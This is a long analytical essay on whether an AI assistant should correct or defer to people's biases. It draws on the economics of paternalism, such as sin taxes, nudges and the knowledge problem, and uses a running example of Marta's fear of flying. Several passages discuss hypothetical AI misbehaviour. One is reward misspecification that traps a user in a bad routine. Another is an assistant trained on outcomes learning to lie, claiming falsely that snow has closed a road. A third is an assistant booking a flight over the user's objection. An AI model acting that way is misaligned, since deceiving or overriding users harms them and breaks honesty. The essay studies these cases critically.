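A system can have exactly the right list of values and still go wrong. Cross and colleagues imagine one that runs a restaurant and cares, as the owners do, about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients mean more meals but less satisfaction. They prove that the two values can be weighted so that more of either is always better, yet the best outcome sacrifices satisfaction completely. In general, a goal of this kind can lead to any outcome where getting more of one value would require giving up some of another, however low people rate that outcome. This is a problem for Armstrong because a bias on the list also changes how much of everything else the system will give up.

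The proof shows that such goals exist, not that training is likely to produce them. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Cross's informal account of the work, concedes that an optimist could call some of the constructions unnatural. It also mentions that guaranteeing the system's ratings stay close to people's in every possible state would rule out the worst cases. If the two never differ by more than 0.05, the state that the system rates highest is at most 0.1 below the best available by people's own ratings. Cross doubts that anyone could check that the ratings are this close everywhere, because a change confined to a tiny region can break the guarantee.

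A spurious item can dominate a system's behavior even when its weight looks modest. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study systems that reward people's means as though they were ends. Like a system that serves a bias, such a system pursues something the person doesn't care about for its own sake, though the two errors aren't quite the same. Their example has three states, which Marta's trips can illustrate with invented numbers. She waits about 100 days between visits to her family, and each day of waiting is worth 0 in this model. She then spends a day driving, worth −1, and a day with them, worth 100. Over the 102 days she averages (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97 a day.

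Suppose an assistant sees how reliably she chooses to drive and gives a day of driving a value of 5, a twentieth of the value of a visit. By this scoring, the usual cycle averages (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 a day, while driving every day scores 5 a day. The assistant therefore keeps her driving forever, at a true value of −1 a day, the worst possible result. The small reward outweighs the large one because she can collect it every day and the large one only rarely.

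Marklund and colleagues also show how a system could acquire such a reward. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, assuming that people judge only what happens within each stretch. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, the method can assign a step towards a goal the value of the goal itself. The proofs cover only simple settings, and the three-state example depends on a valuable state that is hard to revisit and a promising but unpleasant one that is easy to stay in.

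Marta would notice that she was living in her car. The result is relevant to biases because a spurious item's share of the weight poorly predicts its share of the outcome.

### Whether a capable system can work round a bias

Armstrong's own exceptions are the fears of terrorism, flying and, to a lesser extent, crime, which he thinks impose large costs today. He blames these costs partly on governments, which are inefficient and distracted by blame and power struggles. He argues that an AI system without those problems could satisfy the same fears at much lower cost. He may be right, but this is a prediction, and the evidence so far is of large costs. Armstrong calls his case "reasoning by weak analogy" and says that the issue needs more investigation.

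The argument is weak partly because it treats biases as incoherent. Some are narrow, such as refusing to live on the thirteenth floor, and a builder can get round that one by renumbering the floors. But a bias is by definition systematic, and many biases affect a large part of a person's life. Someone who gives too much weight to whatever comes soonest may do so when she eats, saves, studies and sees the dentist. A system that served this bias as a value would encounter it constantly, and each way round it would be another choice between something sooner and something later. This seems closer to the government that regulates bread and then cake, which Armstrong agrees is costly, than to a single cap on the price of bread.

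A reader of Armstrong's essay had another worry about the bread example, that an AI system able to get around people's biases might also get around their preferences. Armstrong replied that the system also satisfies the preference it gets around, and that in the end it should prevent deaths both from terrorist attacks and from other causes.

The reply works if the system has both the bias and the value it interferes with on its list, because it can then look for a plan that serves both well, as the sleeper train does for Marta's fear and her wish to see her family. Another reader described a case where this fails. A customer wants something sweet, wrongly thinks that cucumbers are sweet, and asks for one, so he gets nothing sweet. One answer in the discussion was that a bias is more like wanting something sweet except between two and three in the afternoon, which a shop can handle by stocking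 only sweet things and keeping him out for that hour. But that plan requires the shop to know that he wants something sweet, and the customer who asks for a cucumber has told it only his mistaken request.

Armstrong describes a system that respects a bias "as little as it needs to". To do that, the system has to identify which items on its list deserve only token satisfaction, and a system that has mistaken a bias for a value has failed to do so. It will either serve the bias as fully as it serves friendship or health, which may take a lot of resources, or do the minimum to satisfy everything, including friendship and health. The reader's worry is therefore stronger than Armstrong's reply allows. It is weakest when a demand is so limited that token satisfaction is also full satisfaction, as with Marta's fear, which a trip without a flight satisfies completely.

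### Dividing 100 units

How much harm each error does depends on how values combine. In an invented example, a system has 100 units of a resource to divide among five things that a person values equally. It might mistake a bias for a value and add a sixth thing that she doesn't care about, or mistake a value for a bias and drop one of the five.

Suppose first that each thing brings diminishing returns, so that her total value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts. The best division gives each thing 20 units, for a total value of 5√20, or about 22.4. If the system adds a spurious item with the same weight as the others, each of the six gets 16.7 units, and the five that matter have a total value of 20.4, a loss of about 9%. If it drops a real item, the other four get 25 units each and have a total value of 20, a loss of about 11%. Dropping a real item is slightly worse, as Armstrong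 expects.

The gap also narrows as the list grows. With 50 real values instead of five, the loss is 0.99% from adding a spurious one and 1.01% from dropping a real one. On this assumption, someone who thinks human value has a great many parts should worry less about losing any one of them.

The result is very different if her total value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the five amounts. The best division then scores 14.98, and a spurious sixth item lowers her score by 0.91. Neglecting a real item lowers it by 2.14 if the system leaves 1 unit of that item and by 6.71 if it leaves 0.01 units, and the loss grows without limit as the amount approaches zero. No amount of the other four can make up for having none of the fifth, which is how Yudkowsky thinks of boredom.

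If value is linear, keeping a bias can be worse than losing a value. Suppose her total value is the sum of the five amounts. Dropping one item loses her nothing, because its share is worth just as much when spread over the other four. But if the system adds a spurious item and gives it a weight of 1.01, against 1 for each real item, it puts all 100 units into the spurious item and she gets nothing. At a weight of 0.99, the spurious item would receive no units and do no harm.

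| How her total value adds up | Loss from adding a spurious item | Loss from dropping a real item |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots | About 9% | About 11% |
| Sum of logarithms | 0.91 | No limit |
| Plain sum, with the spurious item weighted highest | Everything | Nothing |

Weight also matters with square roots, though less abruptly. The system then gives each item a share proportional to the square of its weight. A spurious item with about 1.12 times the weight of a real one causes the same loss as dropping a real one. With twice the weight, it causes a loss of about 25%, well over double the loss from dropping a value. With logarithms, a spurious item with five times the weight of a real one causes a loss of only 3.47, while the loss from dropping a value still has no limit.

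The same example can be used to test Armstrong's claim that satisfying biases requires less sacrifice as systems grow more capable. Suppose a bias needs a fixed 5 units. Under the square-root rule, satisfying it lowers the person's total by 2.5% when there are 100 units to share and by 0.025% when there are 10,000. A bias that acts as a sixth value with no natural limit takes a sixth of the units, so it lowers her total by 9% however many there are. Armstrong's claim therefore holds for demands that a system can meet in full, such as Marta's wish not to fly, but not for demands that grow with the means to satisfy them, as the public's wish for protection against terrorism may do.

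Losing a value is therefore much worse than keeping a bias when nothing else can make up for the lost value. When values can substitute for one another, the two errors may be about equally bad, and keeping the bias is worse if the system weights it heavily enough. A system that infers weights from choices is likely to weight a bias heavily whenever the bias strongly affects what someone chooses. The weight will be even higher if training amplifies the biases in people's choices.

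For Marta, more time with her family could probably make up for some fear, so the square-root rule fits her better than the logarithmic one. Under that rule, her two possible losses are similar in size, and Armstrong's argument gives her assistant only a slight reason to defer. A good train service would strengthen that reason. Without one, much depends on how many visits she skips because of the long drive, and the case for correction starts from such losses.

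## The argument that leaving a mistake uncorrected is worse

Suppose Marta would visit her family six times a year if she flew, but visits only twice because the drive is long. If she fears flying only because she has the odds wrong, deferring to her fear means she misses four visits a year. Many economists think losses like this can justify correcting people even when most of them choose well. They argue that whoever corrects people can choose how strongly to do it, and that a mild correction can help those who err a great deal while doing very little harm to everyone else. They don't claim that a bias always does more harm than a lost value.

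### Asymmetric paternalism

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, call policies of this kind asymmetrically paternalistic. For example, a company might enrol new workers in a pension plan and let them leave by making a phone call. Someone who would have put off joining for years gains a lot, and someone with a good reason not to save loses a few minutes. Camerer and colleagues consider a policy worthwhile if

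pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0.

Here p is the share of people who err, B is what each of them gains from the policy, and C is what it costs each person who doesn't err. I is the cost of running the policy and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits, both per person.

If I and ΔΠ are zero, the condition becomes pB > (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C).

If p is instead the probability that one person is mistaken, this is the rule for Marta's assistant, with C in place of V. If B is 10 and C is 40, the corrector should act only if a mistake is more than 80% likely. A running cost of 5 raises the threshold to 90%.

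Anyone who shares Armstrong's fear of losing values will expect C to be large, so the rule will favour leaving people alone. The economists respond by looking for a correction with a smaller C. Suppose a milder policy benefits people who err by only 4 but harms the others by only 1. The threshold falls from 80% to 20%. Marta's assistant could similarly show her the crash figures instead of booking a flight. If that would persuade her half the time when her fear is a bias, B falls from 2 to 1. But if it wastes only a few minutes when her fear is a value, C might fall from 4 to 0.1. The assistant should then show her the figures if it thinks a bias is more than 9% likely.

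### Why a small tax does little harm

Policy makers often defend taxes on cigarettes, alcohol and sugary drinks as a way to discourage harmful behaviour, as Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) note in *Behavioral Public Economics*. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, ask when such taxes benefit the buyers themselves. In their example, a bag of potato chips gives a buyer immediate pleasure v, and K is its price plus the later harm to her health. She should buy the bag if v is greater than K. If she has a self-control problem, however, she counts only a fraction w of K in the shop, and buys whenever v is greater than wK.

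Suppose the price is 1, the harm is 2 and w is 0.9. She buys whenever her pleasure exceeds 2.7, although the price and harm add up to 3. A tax of 0.1 raises her cut-off to 2.79. Buyers with this problem whose pleasure is between 2.7 and 2.79 stop buying, and each is better off by between 0.21 and 0.3. The tax also deters people without the problem whose pleasure is between 3 and 3.1, but they lose at most 0.1 each, because the chips were barely worth buying.

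Halving a small tax roughly halves the benefit to biased buyers but cuts the harm to unbiased ones to a quarter, since it deters half as many of them and each loses half as much. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore find that some tax raises total welfare however few buyers are biased, as long as everyone's welfare counts equally and the government returns the revenue. If levels of pleasure are evenly spread and a share s of buyers have the problem, the best tax is

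s × w(1 − w)K / (s × w² + 1 − s).

They give these figures for a product whose later harm is twice its price:

| Share of buyers with a self-control problem | Fraction of the cost they count | Best tax, as a percentage of the price |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.99 | 3.0 |
| Half | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| All | 0.95 | 15.8 |
| Half | 0.95 | 7.5 |
| Half | 0.90 | 14.9 |
| A fifth | 0.90 | 5.6 |

When the harm is three times the price and half of buyers count only 90% of that harm, the best tax rises to 19.9%. These figures are rough illustrations, not estimates from real markets, but they show that a fairly small bias can justify a noticeable tax. O'Donoghue and Rabin also conjecture that even taxes of 20–30% on potato chips would do little harm to fully rational people, though they call this an open empirical question.

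### How far the argument goes

A simpler example shows how the case for a tax weakens as the tax grows. Suppose each extra unit of tax makes a buyer purchase one item fewer, and biased buyers ignore that each item does them a harm of 4. The government returns all the revenue.

A tax of t makes a buyer give up t units. For an unbiased buyer, the value of these units beyond their cost ranged from almost nothing to t, so she loses t²/2 in all. A biased buyer loses the same enjoyment but avoids harm of 4t, so her net gain is 4t − t²/2. If C is the unbiased buyer's loss and B is the biased buyer's net gain, then by the threshold rule the tax does more good than harm when the share of biased buyers is above t/8.

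| Tax | Loss to an unbiased buyer | Gain to a biased buyer | Share of biased buyers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | More than one in eight |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | More than half |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | It never pays |

At a tax of 8, the enjoyment that biased buyers lose equals the harm they avoid. The best tax is 4 times the share of buyers who are biased, so it is 1 if a quarter are biased.

Returning the tax revenue can leave both groups better off. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, a quarter of people are biased, and without a tax unbiased people would buy 8 units and biased people 12. With a tax of 1 per unit, unbiased people buy 7 and biased people 11. The government collects an average of 8 per person and gives everyone 8 back. An unbiased buyer gets back 1 more than she paid in tax but loses 0.5 in enjoyment. A biased buyer gets back 3 less than she paid but gains 3.5 from buying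 less, so both end up 0.5 better off. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a tax can also make both groups better off on average in their model, provided that w is greater than the share of unbiased buyers.

These averages can hide a large loss to someone whose heavy consumption reflects a value. Suppose a woman knows the harm, loves the product anyway and would buy 20 units without a tax. With the tax, she pays 19 in tax, gets 8 back and loses 0.5 in enjoyment, which leaves her 11.5 worse off. Most of her loss cancels out in the total because other people receive the money. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2018) add that the best tax on sugary drinks also depends on costs to the health system and on how the tax's burden and benefits vary with income.

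The corrector must also know which way people err. If some buyers instead ignored a benefit of 4 per unit, and so bought too little, a tax of 1 would cost each of them 4.5. The tax would then do more good than harm only if those who bought too much outnumbered those who bought too little by more than an eighth of all buyers. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that some people may give the future too much weight, but leave them out of the model because the evidence suggests that impatience is more common. A corrector who misjudges what other people want may therefore do large harm even with a small tax.

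### Bans and replaced choices

A small tax does little harm to an unbiased buyer because she gives up only the units she values least. A ban also takes away the units she values most. If she would have bought 10 units, a ban has the same effect as a tax of 10 and leaves her 50 worse off. The ban would spare a biased buyer of 10 units harm of 40 but take away enjoyment of 50, so she would be worse off too. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that, given what policymakers can realistically know, it is "virtually never" best to tell people what to do and rarely best simply to ban something.

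A ban can still pass the threshold test if the harm is great enough. If each unit did harm of 20 instead of 4, banning 10 units would gain a biased buyer 150 and cost an unbiased one 50, so the ban would do more good than harm if more than a quarter of buyers were biased. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading advocate of "nudges" that steer people without forcing them, accepts this kind of reasoning, writing in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that nudgers might support bans and mandates if the evidence were very strong. He mentions trans fats and seatbelts. But this case for a ban depends on how much harm people do themselves and how many of them are mistaken, not on the fact that a small correction costs unbiased people very little.

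Replacing someone's choice resembles a ban. Marta cannot take a twentieth of a flight, so if her fear is a value, booking the flight puts her through all the terror she wanted to avoid. The economists' argument supports showing her the crash figures or listing the flight first, but it doesn't support the assistant booking the flight for her.

### Letting people sort themselves

O'Donoghue and Rabin also describe a way to correct people that lets them show whether they need it. The government sets a high tax on potato chips and sells a one-cent licence to buy them tax-free in future. People with self-control problems still judge the future sensibly, so when they decide whether to get a licence, they take full account of the harm from eating chips.

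Suppose the full cost is again 3, w is 0.9 and the tax is 0.34. Someone who will get pleasure of 3.5 from a bag of chips buys the licence and eats them tax-free. Someone who will get 2.8 declines it. When she is later tempted in the shop, the price, tax and harm together feel like 0.9 × 3.34, or just over 3, so she doesn't buy. Only people who would have chosen the chips in advance eat them, and the government doesn't need to know who those people are.

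This works only if people know their future tastes and the corrector has identified the right bias. Someone who eats too many chips because she underestimates the harm will also underestimate it when deciding whether to buy the licence. She will buy it, keep overeating chips tax-free and end up worse off than under an ordinary tax. Similarly, letting Marta commit to a flight weeks ahead would help if her fear overcame her only on the morning of the trip, but not if she always misjudged the odds.

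### What the corrector needs to know

The tax example assumes that the planner knows how many buyers are biased and how much harm they do themselves. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) shows that the best policy can depend heavily on such facts and argues that planners rarely know them.

In their analysis, the loss from a mistake is how much worse the chosen option is than the person's best one, multiplied by how often she chooses it. Counting mistakes therefore doesn't measure the loss from them. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, rewording the options greatly changed which public health programmes people chose. But every programme had the same expected number of deaths, 400 out of 600 people. Someone who cared only about that number would have lost nothing by choosing any of them.

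Whether a given rate of error justifies imposing an option on people also depends on how similar their tastes are. Suppose each person has two options, one worth 10 to her and the other worth nothing. She picks the right one with probability α and otherwise tosses a coin, so free choice gives people an average of 5 + 5α. If each option suits half the population, imposing either one gives an average of 5, and free choice is better whenever α is above zero. If the same option suits 80% of people, imposing it gives an average of 8, and free choice is better only if α is above 0.6. If that option suits 95%, α must be above 0.9.

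Manski and Sheshinski give an example in which a planner should remove an option as people become more rational, even though it was the best one to offer when they chose at random. Three customers live at −0.5, 1 and 2 along a street, and there could be stores at 0.5, 1 and 1.6. A customer's loss from using a store is the square of her distance from it. She chooses with random error, following a formula that AI researchers often use, and a parameter q measures how rational she is. If q is 0, customers choose at random and the planner should open only the middle store. At q = 0.5, the planner should open only the two outer stores, and at q = 3, all three. Closing the middle store helps at q = 0.5 because customers at the ends of the street often go there by mistake when a better store is open, and they less often confuse the near outer store with the far one.

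A mistaken belief does no harm unless it changes what someone does. Manski and Sheshinski illustrate this with the choice between routine breast screening and more intensive care, such as more frequent mammograms. Intensive care is better if a woman's risk of cancer is above C/(B + C), where B is the gain if she would develop the disease and C is the loss if she would not. An American guideline sets the threshold at a 1.7% risk over five years, which implies that B is about 58 times C if the guideline follows this rule. A doctor who puts a woman's risk at 10% when it is really 3% still chooses the right care. One who puts it at 1.5% when it is really 2% chooses the wrong care, but the harm is small because the true risk is close to the threshold. Similarly, Marta's exaggerated idea of the danger does her no harm if her dread would keep her off the plane anyway.

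A planner who knows how well each option works on average may still not know whether to let people choose. Suppose drug A would cure 60% of patients and drug B 50%. If patients choose for themselves, between 10% and 100% might be cured, depending on how well they match the drug to their needs. Manski and Sheshinski therefore want economists to stop claiming to have found optimal policies and instead use rules designed for uncertainty, such as minimising the largest possible regret.

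In the tax example, this rule favours a moderate correction. Suppose the planner knows that each unit harms biased buyers by 4 but has no idea what share of buyers are biased. Compared with the best policy, leaving the product untaxed would cost an average of 8 per buyer if everyone is biased, and a tax of 4 would cost the same if nobody is. A tax of 2 would cost at most 2, whatever the share. The planner still needs to know the size of the harm and that people buy too much rather than too little.

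### Preferences that developers might not pass on to AI

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should deliberately leave some human preferences out of their systems. People say they want accurate answers, but they often reward answers that feel right, so training on their approval can teach a system to flatter them. Kazeev and Phan would instead train systems mainly to be competent at solving people's problems, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They would still let systems adapt to differences in values where no external standard shows that one side is right, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

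In Marta's case, an external standard exists for the risk of a crash but not for how much an hour of terror should matter to her. This approach therefore supports correcting her beliefs about the odds and letting her decide how much weight to give her dread.

Kazeev and Phan think scale makes uncorrected preferences more dangerous, because people consult AI systems billions of times a day and small distortions add up. The harm from wrongly correcting values would add up too, and if B and C both grow a thousandfold, the threshold C/(B + C) stays the same. Scale favours correction only if biases compound more than lost values do. Kazeev and Phan give one reason to expect this in corrupt societies, where a system that helped people arrange bribes and favours would reinforce the expectations that sustain corruption.

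But many of the preferences they want to exclude are not biases. They mention that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Some of these adults may be wrong about its effects, but others might hold the same view even if they knew all the facts. A system could refuse to help them because hitting harms children, without deciding whether the parents have misjudged what they want. That reason would not justify overriding a preference like Marta's, which mainly affects her.

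Kazeev and Phan also identify a danger in their own proposal. A system graded only on outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, because a useful lie can score as well as good honest advice. For example, exaggerating how well a treatment works can make patients more likely to stick to it, and leaving out encouraging facts can persuade someone to abandon a hopeless business plan.

Suppose Marta's assistant earns a higher score when she arrives quickly and safely. She flies three times in ten when it shows her the crash figures, and nine times in ten when it falsely tells her that snow has closed the road. Training on that score would favour the lie. If a fixed penalty for lying were subtracted from the score, the assistant would still lie whenever the benefit exceeded the penalty. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a constraint that no benefit can outweigh. The assistant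 may choose what to emphasise and when to raise it, as an honest doctor would, but it may not assert what it represents as false.

An assistant can be honest and still leave open which outcomes should count. Kazeev and Phan say the user's goal should determine this, and that when the goal is contested, choosing the measure is a value judgement. If an honest assistant scores Marta's trips only on speed and safety, it gives no weight to her terror, so its designers have treated her fear as a bias before it offers her any advice.

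## Objections to correcting people's choices

Critics of correction doubt that anyone else is well placed to decide whether Marta's terror should count. They argue that she may have no true preference to discover, that the assistant knows too little about her, that its designers are prone to see mistakes where there are none, and that overriding her would wrong her even if she benefited.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

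Economists who want to correct people's mistakes often say they are serving people's true preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no reason to believe that this inner agent exists.

In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had to choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The gap looks irrational because both groups could go home with the same things. But it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another study, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier,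 than if they chose after lunch. This doesn't show that workers who chose an apple were following their true preference or that choosing a Mars bar was a mistake.

Their argument has three premises:

1. Psychologists can explain such choices by what people pay attention to, without calling any one pattern of attention correct.
2. Economists who call some of the choices errors have not described the correct reasoning that would avoid them.
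3. Correct reasoning may leave two options unranked, so a person can choose inconsistently without making an error.

They support the last premise by imagining Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes, Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory that holds everything ever published. He knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. He may still find that these facts don't settle which is better overall, and he feels the same pull as Joe towards whichever is displayed more prominently. Giving in to it would break no rule of reasoning. He could decide to always take the fruit for consistency, but that wouldn't show that Joe had preferred fruit all along.

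The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can tell what Joe prefers without assuming he has an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe may also care about small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria to buy cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking him which regret reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on where he is. Hausman's reply works for people whose regrets all favor the same choice, which an observer can check by asking them in more than one setting.

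People sometimes correct themselves on reflection. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these choices conflict with the theory of rational choice he defended. When he rewrote the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets, he saw that in both pairs, the two options differed only on the same 11 tickets. He reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues do not object to this, but they point out that he could have become consistent by reversing his first choice instead.

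Defenders of correction can give up the inner agent and say that a true preference is the one a person ought to have, given her own desires and the rules of consistency. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, accepts those rules for the sake of argument and shows that they may still not pick out one preference. She describes three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
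| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Someone who prefers whichever of two flats is better on more criteria will prefer D to C, E to D and C to E. To be consistent, she must change at least one of these preferences, but consistency doesn't determine which, and her desires may not either. Economists who conclude that she must already have a precise ranking for them to discover commit what Thoma calls the precision fallacy.

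This objection still leaves many mistakes to correct. Infante and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to speak of a mistake when customers pay more than they need to for identical energy, because the cheaper option is better whatever anyone thinks of it. The odds of a plane crash are also a matter of fact, but how much Marta's terror should count is not. If her own attitudes don't settle that question, an assistant that settles it is making up her mind for her, which is different from removing a bias or overriding a settled value.

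Sometimes someone has to correct another person's choices. A doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about risk contradict one another. One published method estimates how far a patient's answers depart from a standard model of rational choice and removes the departures. As a simple example with money, suppose she can have £200 for certain or an even chance of £500 or nothing. If she sees both options as gains, the gamble is worth £250 on average and she takes it. If she thinks of the £200 as already hers, the gamble is an even chance of gaining £300 or losing £200. If losses count double for her, it is worth 150 − 200 = −50 and she refuses it. Counting losses and gains equally makes it worth 50, so the corrected ranking puts the gamble first however she looks at it.

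This corrected ranking could be the patient's true preference, which her dislike of losses had hidden, or it could be a consistent summary of her answers that the doctor made because he needed one. Infante and colleagues call making such a summary regularisation, and they do not object to it as long as nobody claims to have found an error in the patient's reasoning. The summary can guide a doctor who must decide for her, but it gives him no grounds for telling her, once she wakes up, that she was wrong to refuse the gamble.

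### What a corrector would have to know

Even if Marta has a true preference, other people may be bad at finding it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people know far more about their own lives than anyone else can, and care more about how they go. Society has only general presumptions, which may be wrong, and officials are likely to apply even the right ones to the wrong people. Mill concluded that people's lives go better when they choose for themselves how to live.

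Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, thinks this is usually true but says behavioural research has given it "a real battering". To choose well, you have to predict how you will feel as well as know how you feel now. Outsiders may also know more when the question is technical. Sunstein describes a man who wants to lose weight and eats lunch in restaurants every day without knowing the calorie content of his meals. The man is the authority on what he enjoys, but not on what he is eating. Similarly, Marta knows what her dread is like, but the assistant knows the crash rate.

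Correcting people's choices, rather than just giving them facts, requires a lot of information. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) that planners need to know not just that a bias exists but how strong it is, how much it varies from person to person, how it interacts with other biases, how far people already correct for it themselves, and how a policy would change those efforts.

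Interactions between biases matter because one bias can cancel out another. Suppose, as before, that the time saved by flying is worth 3 to Marta, her dread would take away 4, and driving is worth 1. She is right to drive. But suppose she exaggerates the danger by 4 and expects her dread to take away only 1. She then judges flying to be worth 3 − 1 − 4 = −2, and drives. If the assistant corrects only her view of the danger, she judges flying to be worth 2, so she flies and gets −1, which is 2 less than she would have got by driving. Showing people accurate figures can therefore harm them if it corrects only one of their biases.

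A policy can overcorrect people who already correct for their own bias. In the earlier tax example, biased buyers ignore a harm of 4 per unit, and a tax of 4 leaves each of them 8 better off. Suppose one buyer knows her weakness and has trained herself to shop as if every unit cost 3 more than it does. She then ignores a harm of only 1 per unit, so the same tax leaves her 4 worse off. If she drops her rule because the tax makes it unnecessary, she gains only 0.5. A planner who measured her bias in a laboratory, where she could not use her rule, would expect the tax to leave her 8 better off.

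The best reply is that planners don't have to know everything if they keep the correction small. A tax of 1 would leave this buyer 0.5 better off even with her rule in place. Rizzo and Whitman's objection is therefore stronger against large corrections than small ones. But if the buyer overcorrects and shops as if every unit cost 5 more, she already buys too little, and even a tax of 1 leaves her 1.5 worse off.

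### Who decides what counts as a mistake

A corrector who is merely ignorant could err in either direction, but some critics think that people who look for biases are inclined to find too many. Gigerenzer, whose estimate of road deaths after September 2001 suggests that people made a deadly mistake, argues in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018) that researchers tend to see biases even where there are none.

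One of his examples concerns coin tosses. Many people think that heads, heads, tails is more likely than three heads in a row. Researchers have treated this as an error, because any three tosses are equally likely to produce either. But in four tosses, four of the 16 possible sequences contain heads, heads, tails somewhere, and only three contain three heads in a row. People may have been thinking of a longer run of tosses, in which case they were right, and a researcher who doesn't consider this will mistake a sound intuition for a bias.

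Researchers can also mistake their own values for those of the people they study. Thoma notes that advocates of nudging tend to presume that people really prefer the healthier of two foods, without offering a model of people's preferences that would show this. She also argues that methods for removing bias from risky choices push people towards risk neutrality. When someone's attitudes could be made consistent in several ways, an analyst can easily assume that the person already holds the set of attitudes the analyst favours.

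The economist Edward Glaeser argued in 2006 that officials also make mistakes, and have less reason than consumers to correct them because they don't suffer the consequences of choosing badly for someone else. A company may also find it cheaper to influence a few officials than to mislead millions of customers. This is a good reason to distrust officials, but a weaker reason to expect them to make one of the two errors more than the other. A company that profits from its customers' mistakes would want officials to leave those mistakes alone.

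*What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) gives more direct evidence that people mistake differences in values for errors. In its experiment, some participants decided which payments others could choose from, such as a smaller sum sooner or a larger sum later. These participants often removed the impatient options, even though they could have given advice instead, and they believed that this helped the choosers.

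They did so even when all the payments were delayed. The usual reason for calling impatience a mistake is that money available immediately tempts people away from their own plans, but here nobody could have money immediately. Participants acted as if they wanted other people to live up to their own ideals, and didn't seem to be removing options that they wished they could resist themselves. Their choices in the laboratory also predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported. The experiment doesn't show that professional regulators behave the same way, but it suggests that good intentions are a poor safeguard.

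A slant of this kind makes the value-as-bias error more frequent without making any single case of it worse. Suppose a corrector examines 1,000 patterns of choice, of which 300 are biases and 700 are values. A careful corrector and a slanted one both spot 240 of the biases, but the slanted one mistakes three times as many values for biases:

| | Careful corrector | Slanted corrector |
|---|---|---|
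| Biases called biases | 240 | 240 |
| Values called biases | 70 | 210 |
| Chance that a pattern called a bias is one | 77% | 53% |
| Total loss from overriding values, at 4 each | 280 | 840 |

Overriding a value does 4 units of harm in both columns. If leaving a bias alone does 2, overriding a choice is again justified only when the choice is more than 67% likely to reflect a bias. The careful corrector should therefore act on its findings, but the slanted one should not. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally harmful could still oppose correction because mistaking a value for a bias happens much more often.

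Defenders of correction can respond by demanding better evidence. Many economists suspect that car buyers give too little weight to the cost of fuel. Sunstein replies that this suspicion is not evidence, since buyers may know the cost and care more about size or power. Researchers can test this by giving some buyers the figures and seeing whether they choose differently. If they don't, ignorance of the figures probably didn't cause their choices. Such tests guard against slanted judgement better than good intentions do, although somebody still has to decide which conditions make a test fair.

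### Being overridden for one's own good

Marta might still have a complaint even if a corrector has good evidence and gets her case right. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron worries about what happens to people's self-respect when others manipulate their choices, even if the others are right about what is good for them. If people have a claim to run their own lives, and don't lose it by choosing badly, then someone who bypasses their judgement wrongs them even when the result is good for them.

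Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch use a similar idea to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence. In their view, exploiting flaws in a person's decision-making takes away some of her control over the decision, whereas rational persuasion does not. The assistant may therefore show Marta the crash figures, but it may not exploit her tendency to take the first option by listing the flight first.

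Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler reply that some influence of this sort is unavoidable, because a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter and a booking page has to list something first. This is true, but the designer doesn't have to choose an order for its effect on Marta. The page could list the cheapest option first or put the options in random order. Infante and colleagues raise the deeper problem that the person whose control Hausman and Welch want to protect seems to be the same inner rational agent, someone who can be moved only by good reasons.

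Even gentle influence can burden people, and economists can measure some of that burden. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, studied home energy reports, which compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. Evaluators usually count the energy these reports save and subtract the cost of producing them, but leave out the burdens on the household, such as time, effort, a colder house or the discomfort of feeling judged.

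Allcott and Kessler first sent people some reports to show them what the reports were like. They then offered choices, with real money at stake, between further reports and different sums. For instance, a household that would rather have the reports and $5 than $9 alone values the reports at more than $4. People could also show that they would give up money to stop the reports. After adding the benefits to everyone else from lower energy use and subtracting the cost of the programme, the researchers found that the reports did more good than harm, but that the usual method overstated the gain by a factor of five. They also estimated that sending reports only to suitable households would roughly double the gain.

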